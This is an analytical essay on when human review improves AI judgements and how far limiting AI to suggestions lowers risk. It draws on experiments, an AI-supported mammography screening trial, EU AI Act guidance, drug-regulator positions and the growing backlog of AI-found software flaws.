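Review raises accuracy above a only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). When AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This ratio must exceed 19 when AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. As AI improves at a task, a reviewer therefore needs much better judgement to avoid lowering accuracy. The delegation model of Huang and colleagues leaves out this risk.

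The pooled averages combine experiments with very different results, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain most of the differences. The experiments also predate today's models. AI now beats people at more tasks than it did in 2023, so cases like the hotel reviews have probably become more common and cases like the bird images rarer.

### Choosing, creating and checking

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared types of task. Synergy was negative for decision tasks (g = −0.27, 95% CI −0.44 to −0.10) and positive for creation tasks (g = 0.19, 95% CI −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the positive result for creation tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the comparisons involved them.

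The analysis can't show whether people and AI work together better on checkable tasks or on uncheckable ones, so this result is not clear support for the allocation rule, even though the rule also sends AI towards creative work. The analysis defines a decision as a choice from a fixed set of options and creation as an open-ended response, and neither definition depends on ground truth. Code therefore counts as creation, although tests can show that it is wrong, and choosing which idea to fund counts as a decision, although no fact will settle it.

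The negative result for decisions applies to a person and an AI deciding together, so it doesn't mean that people should decide alone either. If the AI is the stronger of the two, leaving it out would make the decisions even worse.

The way experimenters divided the work may explain part of the difference. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and then a person made the same decision. Creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the insight while AI fills in the routine parts. Vaccaro and colleagues think decisions might go better if AI did only the parts it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to confirm this.

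### Learning when to trust AI

People can learn when to overrule AI only by finding out whether they or the AI was right, and most of the experiments gave them no way to find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without any practice. Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, telling people the correct answer after each case.

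The table shows synergy with and without feedback. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which serve roughly the same purpose as confidence intervals.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| **AI explained its answers** | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Synergy tended to be positive with feedback and negative without it, but only the −0.31 for explanations without feedback clearly differs from zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, as GPT-4's written reasons seem to have done for some of the competition screeners.

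This is a correlation between studies. None of the 74 compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, and the ten that provided feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the factors in the original analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. However, the figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 comparisons.

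If the effect is real, it gives people a reason to work with AI on judgements that they can check soon afterwards. Someone who sorts customer complaints could learn within weeks which mistakes to expect from the AI. A manager who makes one sales forecast a term would need years to see 30 outcomes, and the company would probably have replaced the AI several times by then.

### The consultants and the wrong brand

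The best-known experiment in this area seems at first to fit the allocation rule perfectly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training in using it.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas and drafting a press release. Graders scored their answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training.

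The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. This problem had a right answer, which 84% of the consultants without AI found, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the training. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the consultants without AI.

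The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and their answers scored higher for coherence (6.9 and 7.3, against 5.9 without AI). A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often. According to MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua explained that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends."

But the researchers had designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, and only a careful reading of the interviews showed that the obvious answer was wrong. They had also confirmed in advance that GPT-4 did the shoe tasks well, and those tasks included analysis as well as creative work. The experiment therefore compares tasks by whether GPT-4 could do them, not by whether their answers could be checked. A newer model might read the interviews correctly, and then the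 consultants who followed it would be right.

Many of the consultants failed to notice that AI had led them to the wrong answer, even though they were skilled, were working in their own field, and had results that could affect their bonuses. Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't measure GPT-4's accuracy on its own, so we can't tell from the trial whether the consultants improved on its answers.

### Splitting the cases instead of sharing them

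If people do badly when they review every AI answer, an organisation could let AI decide some cases and people decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw the correct answer after every statement.

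GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true. If x is the calibrated probability that a statement is true, an AI that picks the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. A person should then decide the case whenever

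V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

The researchers estimated V from the answers of 1,501 people. The condition held when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. At an x of 0.5, AI could do no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When AI was more certain, people who saw its estimate did worse than if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested several ways of dividing the work between humans and AI, using about 2,000 other people. The last column shows the average time people spent per statement, including the statements that AI decided alone.

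| | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| **People see AI's estimate** | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| **AI alone** | 73.3% | None |
| **AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest alone** | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| **AI decides the confident cases, people see its estimate for the rest** | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Splitting the cases between people and AI gave the best results and saved more than half of the human work. The split beat AI alone by 1.6 percentage points because people took over the cases where AI was unsure. Showing them AI's estimate for those cases made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because an estimate near 50% gives little information.

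The people in this experiment underused AI, while the consultants had relied on it too much. They mostly gave AI's estimates the right weight but were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when AI's estimate was certain than when it was completely uncertain, though this did little harm to their accuracy.

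These people did slightly worse than AI alone, even though they received outcome feedback. Feedback may help less than Berger and colleagues hope, or 40 statements may be too few to learn from.

The experiment used untrained people and a single type of question. Part of their advantage on the uncertain cases may have come from a search engine that GPT-4o didn't have, and many current AI systems can search the web. The ground truth was also imperfect. When the researchers reread 50 of the statements, they disagreed with three of the official labels and found three more statements that could not be settled with the available evidence.

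### When confidence is a poor guide

Splitting the cases works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested the same approach on harder and more varied questions. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public answered 1,886 items from nine collections, which covered specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and the detection of deception.

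The researchers left out one collection, on which GPT-5-mini was almost always right. On the rest, the model scored 68.9%, while a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best method of sending uncertain items to people scored 69.3%, a gain so small that it could easily be due to chance.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored about 78%. The actual methods scored far lower because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception items, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

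Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items on which AI was least confident by showing them GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 points on the items that AI had right, but by only 5 points on those it had wrong, which could be chance. People therefore improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions, and there is little sign that they caught AI's mistakes.

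People did about as well as AI on one collection, where the task was to spot hidden agendas. They scored 83.3% and AI scored 81.7%, a difference of one item out of 60. People tended to notice social manipulation, while AI noticed technical threats. A person and an AI could complement each other on this kind of task if someone found a better signal than confidence for dividing the items between them.

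The comparison puts people at a disadvantage because the items included postgraduate science questions and the study did not recruit participants for their expertise. Specialists would probably have been right more often on the items AI got wrong. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would have made fewer errors for them to find.

### Experts with time to find out the truth

Trained experts did well with AI in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

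Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers (95% CI 76.4 to 84.2), compared with 73.8% (95% CI 68.9 to 78.3) without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer, so using AI did not lead to more false alarms. It also left radiologists with fewer images to read.

The trial had much firmer ground truth than the breast pilots that Lebovitz and colleagues studied in a US hospital, where the ground truth was mostly one radiologist's opinion. Gommers and colleagues counted cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years after screening. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. That difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

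The result is evidence against leaving this checkable judgement to people alone, because two radiologists without AI missed more cancers than radiologists with it. The trial doesn't show whether radiologists improve on AI, since no group of women had their images read by AI alone.

Like the best fact-checking method, the design used AI's assessment to determine how much human attention each case received. But here at least one radiologist read every mammogram, which seems wise because a missed cancer can be fatal.

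### When a program does the checking

People don't have to check work themselves if a program such as the proof checker Lean can do it. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean is good at catching sign errors that a tired reader could easily miss on page 40, since a single wrong sign usually makes a proof step fail. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because no group of people could have read 722 manuscripts in a day.

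Lean proves only the statement that someone has typed in. If that statement leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, a flawless proof can still fail to answer the original question. A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement with the problem, which is usually far quicker than checking the proof. The person still judges meaning, while the program checks the proof, the part with the clearest right answers. For the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, readers still have to follow the argument themselves.

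### Spending a limited number of human checks

Most offices have no automatic checker like Lean. A second AI model can check the first one's work, but somebody has to find out how far to trust its checks. Cho and Sun used sampled reviews to do this in their study of financial questions. Repeated revision raised the share of correct answers from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth, still too low to meet their limit of 5% wrong answers.

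Even when the second model had to score an answer at least 0.95 out of 1 in five consecutive rounds before it was released, 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. People can review a sample to find out which scores are reliable.

If 5% of answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 45 would be 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 45 answers can therefore be about 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 230 answers without an error. Cho and Sun's method uses the same logic but needs many more reviews, because it tests 30 possible release rules at once and has to allow for one looking good by luck.

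Increasing the number of human reviews from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the share of questions released without review from 2.5% to 24%. With 1,000 reviews, the method approved a release rule in only 3 of 30 runs. The method also needs more reviews when the error rate is closer to the limit. In simulations, 600 reviews were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no way of choosing which answers to review can avoid this steep increase.

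Whether the initial reviews save work overall depends on how many questions a firm handles. If 5,000 reviews let it skip review on 24% of later questions, it has to process about 21,000 later questions before it has avoided as many reviews as it did at the start. A bank might handle that many in a month, while a small business might never do so. The saving comes sooner if the initial sample is real work that experts would have had to review anyway.

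The experiment used answers from a financial benchmark, which the researchers corrected where necessary, in place of human experts' judgements. Real experts make mistakes and disagree, so the error rate among released answers would be less certain in practice. The method is also of little use on difficult work. For a set of especially hard questions, 800 reviews were too few to approve any release rule at the 5% limit, so people would have had to handle every question.

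### Who should make a checkable judgement?

When a judgement can be checked, an organisation can find out who should make it by collecting cases with known answers and scoring its people, the AI, and the two working together. With two hundred cases, each score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a gap as large as the one between people and AI on the hotel reviews.

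If people are clearly better, they should decide, and AI's answer is worth showing them as a second opinion. They will use that opinion better if they regularly learn the right answers. If AI is clearly better, a person who reviews everything may well lower its accuracy, so that person's time is better spent reviewing a random sample to check that AI is still as good as it was in the test. If they are about equally good but make different mistakes, splitting the cases between them can be more accurate than using either alone, provided that AI's confidence or some other signal shows which cases to send to people.

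High stakes can justify more human involvement than accuracy alone would. A hospital might keep a radiologist on every scan because somebody has to be accountable for the result, or because the AI might fail on a new scanner in a way that earlier tests didn't reveal. But the hospital should still measure what the radiologist adds, since a person who approves every AI result offers little protection.

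If the product team uses AI to flag mismatched figures in a market summary that contains 200 figures, a team member can look up the flagged ones, then check a random 45 of the others to estimate how many errors the AI missed. If all 45 are right, the team can be about 90% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged figures are wrong. That might be acceptable for background statistics, but the team should look up the few figures its budget depends on.

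The forecast of first-term sales can also be checked, but the team will see only one result before its next decision. The team can't tell from one result whose forecasts are better, so it can average its own independent estimate with the AI's, as in the example of the ten managers. According to Berger and colleagues, researchers have often found synergy when they combined independent human and AI judgements statistically.

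## Does limiting AI to exploration lower the risk?

AI already makes many checkable judgements better than people do, so accuracy is often a weak reason to keep those judgements for people. A supporter of the allocation rule could instead defend it as a safety measure, because it limits AI to exploration, where it supplies options or drafts but doesn't decide or act. For the same number of suggestions, this is safer than letting AI act alone. But the advantage shrinks and can disappear when people receive more suggestions than they can check or start approving them out of habit.

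### What makes a suggestion risky?

Risk depends on how likely harm is, how large it would be, and how likely someone is to catch the problem in time. If a company acts on every proposal that passes review, its average loss is

expected harm = n × p × (1 − c) × H

where n is the number of proposals, p is the chance that a proposal has a serious flaw, c is the chance that someone catches the flaw before it does damage, and H is the cost of a flaw that nobody catches. If 10% of proposals have a flaw, reviewers catch 80% of flaws, and a missed one costs $5,000, the average loss per proposal is 0.1 × 0.2 × $5,000, or $100.

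The average loss does not show how large a single loss could be. A proposal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 flaw also has an average loss of $100 at the same catch rate. A small company could survive many losses of $5,000 but perhaps not a single loss of $500,000.

It also matters when an error is caught. A bookkeeper who spots a wrong payment the day before it goes out prevents the loss, but a year later may only be able to record it.

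### The case for an exploratory role

Limiting AI to exploration can lower the risk because its suggestions have no effect until someone acts on them. An AI agent that can send payments might empty an account before anyone notices. If it can only suggest payments, a person has to send them and can refuse. This protects against both mistakes and systems that pursue aims their users would reject, as long as the person can recognise a bad suggestion.

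People can also start with steps they can undo. A shop that tries a suggested price for a week can go back to the old one, so a bad suggestion costs it a week's profit at most.

Later tests can then catch much of what the first reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of flawed designs, a prototype test catches 70% and a small customer trial catches 50%. If the checks miss flaws independently, only 3% of the flawed designs (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) reach a full launch. A company with such checks can use an AI that is often wrong, which would be reckless if the AI acted directly. But if the checks tend to miss the same flaws, as many as 20% could get through, which is no better than the reviewer alone.

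### Preparatory work under the EU AI Act

European law uses similar reasoning. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the specific uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas such as education, employment, public benefits and border control. Article 6(3) exempts such a system from the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes this assessment itself and has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

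| Condition | A use that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow procedural task** | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or hiding some of them |
| **Improving finished human work** | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different outcome |
| **Detecting patterns in past decisions** | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Replacing a grade without proper human review |
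| **Preparatory task** | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in the case |

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that profiles people, meaning it analyses their personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. Providers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses parts that work together as one system. Requiring a person to be involved isn't enough to avoid it either.

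The exemption is therefore much narrower than the exploratory role. If an AI system drafts three possible decisions on a benefits claim and an official picks one, this could count as exploration under the allocation rule. But the Commission would probably not call it preparatory, because the drafts are specific to the case and shape its outcome. The Commission assesses how far the AI influences the decision, which is a better guide to risk than whether a person makes the final choice.

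Most brainstorming needs no exemption, because slogans and product ideas fall outside the eight areas. High-risk uses are also legal if the system meets the Act's requirements, which include human oversight.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by December.

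The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready, and the first of these came out only in October 2026.

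### Drug discovery in the United States and Europe

Drug regulators also worry less about AI when it only suggests candidates. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), on AI that produces information about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The guidance doesn't cover AI in drug discovery, where companies look for molecules worth testing (Big Molecule Watch, *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

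The FDA's guidance leaves out discovery without declaring it safe. The agency bases its decisions on evidence about a drug, which usually doesn't include how a company first thought of the molecule. In July 2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed the guidance as a draft awaiting its final version.

In a reflection paper adopted in 2024, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts that the risk of using AI in drug discovery may be low, according to LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). But a company that includes the AI's results in the evidence it submits for approval should follow the principles for non-clinical development, the laboratory and animal work that comes before human trials. The same AI output can therefore need more scrutiny once a company submits it as evidence.

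The EMA also avoids a single label for risk. RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML* reports that the agency replaced "high risk" with "high patient risk" and "high regulatory impact", partly because the AI Act had given "high risk" a legal meaning. An AI error can harm a patient directly or mislead the regulator. EMA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* presents the reflection paper as the agency's current thinking.

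Drug discovery is close to the ideal case for limiting AI to exploration, because a bad molecule usually fails in the laboratory, where it costs the company money but harms no patient. Most office work has no equivalent of laboratory tests or animal studies. For example, a company often discusses an AI's suggested strategy only in a meeting before adopting it.

### Good options that never reach the list

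When AI proposes the options, a reviewer can reject bad ones but can't choose one that was left out. Suppose a town council asks AI how to reduce traffic outside a school and gets ten sensible changes to the road. All ten would pass review, but if the best solution was to change the school's starting time, the council may never consider it.

For the same reason, a visa tool that hides documents can't use the procedural exemption. An official can't take account of a document they never see, however carefully they read the rest.

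When AI selects from an existing set, people can check what it left out. If it shortlists 20 of 500 job applicants, the employer can read 30 of the other 480 at random. If one in ten of the 480 deserved an interview, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. When AI produces an open-ended list of ideas, there are no rejected items to sample, so the council would have to collect its own ideas, or ask parents and teachers, to find out what the AI missed.

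### When the reviewer leans towards the draft

Anchoring, which changed the conclusions of doctors and competition screeners, lowers the catch rate. A fall from 80% to 60% doubles the share of flaws that get through, from 20% to 40%.

It also makes a second opinion less useful, because two reviewers who read the same persuasive draft are likely to miss the same flaws.

Polished writing adds to the problem. In an essay on AI in organisations, Fahn and Li point out that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs that someone had put work into a document. AI can now produce all three without that work, so a busy reader has lost a quick way to decide which documents need closer attention.

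### One blind spot in many places

People who use the same AI system tend to get similar ideas, so their ideas may share the same flaw. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals has a 1% chance of adopting a flawed plan for its drug stocks. On average, one will adopt a flawed plan, whether they plan separately or all follow the same AI advice.

Following the same advice makes the hospitals fail together. If they plan independently, the chance that more than five fail at once is about one in 2,000. If they all follow the same advice, there is a 1% chance that all hundred do. A hospital that runs out of a drug can borrow from its neighbours unless they have run out too, so a shared failure may do far more than a hundred times the harm of a single one.

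As with the ten teams' lists, no single hospital would see this risk in its own records.

### More proposals than people can check

Suppose AI suggests ten changes a month to how a company handles orders. One in ten has a serious flaw, the staff catch 80% of flaws, and the company carries out every change that passes. On average, 0.2 flawed changes get through each month (10 × 0.1 × 0.2).

The company then asks for a hundred proposals a month. The staff have no more time than before, so they read faster and catch only 60% of flaws. Now 4 flawed changes get through each month (100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4).

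| | Proposals a month | Flaws caught | Flawed changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low volume, no review** | 10 | 0% | 1 |
| **Low volume, careful review** | 10 | 80% | 0.2 |
| **High volume, careful review** | 100 | 80% | 2 |
| **High volume, hurried review** | 100 | 60% | 4 |

Ten times as many proposals raise the average number of missed flaws from 0.2 to 2, and hurried reading doubles it to 4. A hundred reviewed proposals do more damage than ten unreviewed ones. To get back to 0.2 without reducing the volume, the staff would have to catch 98% of flaws.

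The risk is much lower if the company carries out only one proposal a month, picked at random from those that pass. The chance that the chosen proposal is flawed then rises from about 2% with ten proposals to about 4% with a hundred. Long lists are therefore reasonable for tasks like choosing a slogan, where people discard most of the options, but dangerous when people act on every option that looks acceptable.

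A company could ask a second AI system to screen the proposals. Suppose it rejects half of the flawed ones and a tenth of the sound ones. Of the original hundred, 86 still reach the staff, so screening saves them little reading. If the staff stay as careful as before, the number of flawed changes that get through falls from 4 to 2. But Fahn and Li warn that people tend to look less closely once an algorithm has made an initial check. If the staff caught only 20% of the flawed proposals that reached them, 4 would get through, as many as without screening.

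Screening also creates work, because someone has to redo the sound proposals it rejects. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model an office where AI produces work, an AI judge screens it and people give final approval. In their model, screening increases the amount of finished work when people are the bottleneck, but more screening can reduce it when the AI doing the work has no spare capacity, because unnecessary revisions crowd out new work. The judge's usefulness therefore depends on where the bottleneck is as well as on how accurate the judge is.

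The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks AI, not people, should check AI's work. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", because tired reviewers end up approving everything. AI checking can work where the check is formal, as with mathematical proofs, but Fahn and Li argue in effect that strategy, policy and much software design have no such check. An AI judge may also miss the same errors as the AI that produced the work. A simpler remedy that fits Monperrus's rule is to ask the AI for ten proposals instead of a hundred.

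### The queue of software flaws

Something similar has happened in software security. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and anyone can report a possible flaw to them. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described maintainers overwhelmed by AI-written reports that lacked specific details or didn't identify real errors.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to its AI models to look for flaws. A finding changes nothing until someone confirms it and writes a fix, so the AI's role is exploratory. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this count includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any sorting. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, or about 17%.

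In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity found 217 flaws marked "fixed" and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been repaired. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, and Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this count includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Even so, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported.

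The queue is growing, although some delay is normal because patches take time. Between early September and early November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813 and the number marked "fixed" rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial reason to be critical, but Cornelißen checked its individual figures against Anthropic's and found them correct.

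Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. This leaves the maintainers to do the checking instead of Anthropic's reviewers. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. It had not yet reached a verdict on the other nine.

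So at most 15 of those 34 reports were right, while the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The curl figure comes from one project and may not be typical. The 94% rate may not apply to the unreviewed findings, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious.

Finding the flaws is useful, and the reports didn't create them. So far attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. The damage is mostly lost time, because a maintainer who spends a morning disproving a false report has less time to fix a real flaw. Security flaws are fairly easy to check, and work that is harder to check could produce a longer queue of unchecked results.

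Offices have a similar problem with "workslop", Fahn and Li's term for AI-written documents that look finished but have little substance. Whoever writes one saves an hour, but colleagues then have to work out whether it is any good, extra work that Fahn and Li call an evaluation tax. Employers tend to reward people for the documents they produce and don't see careful checking, so staff have good reason to write more and check less. Fahn and Li suggest promoting people who catch errors and putting more effort into defining a correct result before the work begins.

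### When a draft becomes the decision

An organisation can officially limit AI to exploration while its staff stop exploring alternatives to what it suggests. A manager might compare the AI's suggested supplier with several others at first, but six months later order from the suggested one without comparing, even though no one decided to let AI choose suppliers.

A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws in the proposals they read, but approves a quarter of proposals without reading them, catches only 60% of flaws overall. This is the same rate as the hurried review in the table, although the reviewer may still think of themselves as careful.

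In October 2025, the professional services firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including references to papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation. Fahn and Li argue that the fault lay in leaving the AI's work unchecked rather than in using AI.

A change in use can also have legal consequences in the EU. A tool that sorts applications by course could be exempt from the high-risk class. If a college buys such a tool and then uses it to choose students, the change of purpose could give the college the legal duties of a provider, as the European Commission explains in the general part of its draft.

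Managers can look for this drift by recording how often staff approve a draft unchanged and how long they spend on it. Because a high approval rate may just mean the drafts are good, a better test is to add a few deliberately flawed drafts and count how many the staff catch.

### Ideas that do harm without a test in between

Some ideas can't be tried out before they take effect. If a company announces that it will close a factory, skilled workers may leave at once, and cancelling the closure won't bring them all back. The company can't learn this from a pilot, because the announcement itself does the damage. Other ideas can be tested, but the results come too late, as in Wei's example of a new diet.

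An idea can also do harm when the wrong person acts on it. An attacker can use the description of an unpatched software flaw as easily as a maintainer can. Anthropic therefore keeps the details of its findings out of the public ledger until the maintainers have had time to write a fix. Until then, each entry shows a hash, a code computed from the details, which lets people confirm later what Anthropic had found without revealing the details now.

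Limiting AI to suggestions gives little reassurance for such ideas, because the only protection comes from the people who see the suggestion, and they may have just one chance to respond correctly.

### When the role does lower the risk

Limiting AI to exploration gives the most protection when each suggestion goes through a real test before it takes full effect. The test has to measure the outcome itself, such as whether orders arrive on time, and not just another person's opinion of whether the plan looks sensible. In the example with a hundred proposals and hurried review, a trial that catches three-quarters of the flaws that review misses would cut the number that get through from 4 a month to 1.

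The person who judges the result shouldn't have seen the AI's draft. This is easy to arrange in a trial, because someone can time deliveries without knowing who proposed the route. It is harder when people choose between ideas, since they have to read them, but giving them plain descriptions without the AI's arguments would help.

Limiting the volume helps because people can then check each proposal properly. If careful review takes two hours and the staff have 20 hours a month, the company should ask for about ten proposals. If review catches 80% of flaws and the trial catches three-quarters of the rest, one flawed change would get through about every 20 months. The company would lose some good ideas, but imperfect judges would make only a modestly better choice from a list ten times as long. Cornelißen runs a small search for software flaws on this principle and checks each finding before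 reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings. His projects may be easier than Anthropic's, so the smaller volume may not be the only reason for his high fix rate.

Suggestions should also come from varied sources, including people who haven't seen the AI's list. This variety is the main protection against missing options and shared blind spots, which careful review can't fix.

Reversible steps limit the damage from whatever the other safeguards miss. A company can try a change on 5% of its orders before applying it to the rest, so a flaw affects only those orders. It should check how hard the change would be to reverse before it starts, because a new supplier may want a two-year contract and staff may forget the old procedure.

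Few organisations will meet all these conditions for every task, and they don't need to for tasks like writing slogans. When a step is irreversible and no test is possible, people should treat the AI's suggestion like any other advice on a major decision, and spend more time on the evidence than on the draft. The team developing a product for students can often avoid this situation. Committing all its savings to one idea at once could ruin the team, but it could first spend a tenth of the money on a prototype and decide about the rest after students have used it.
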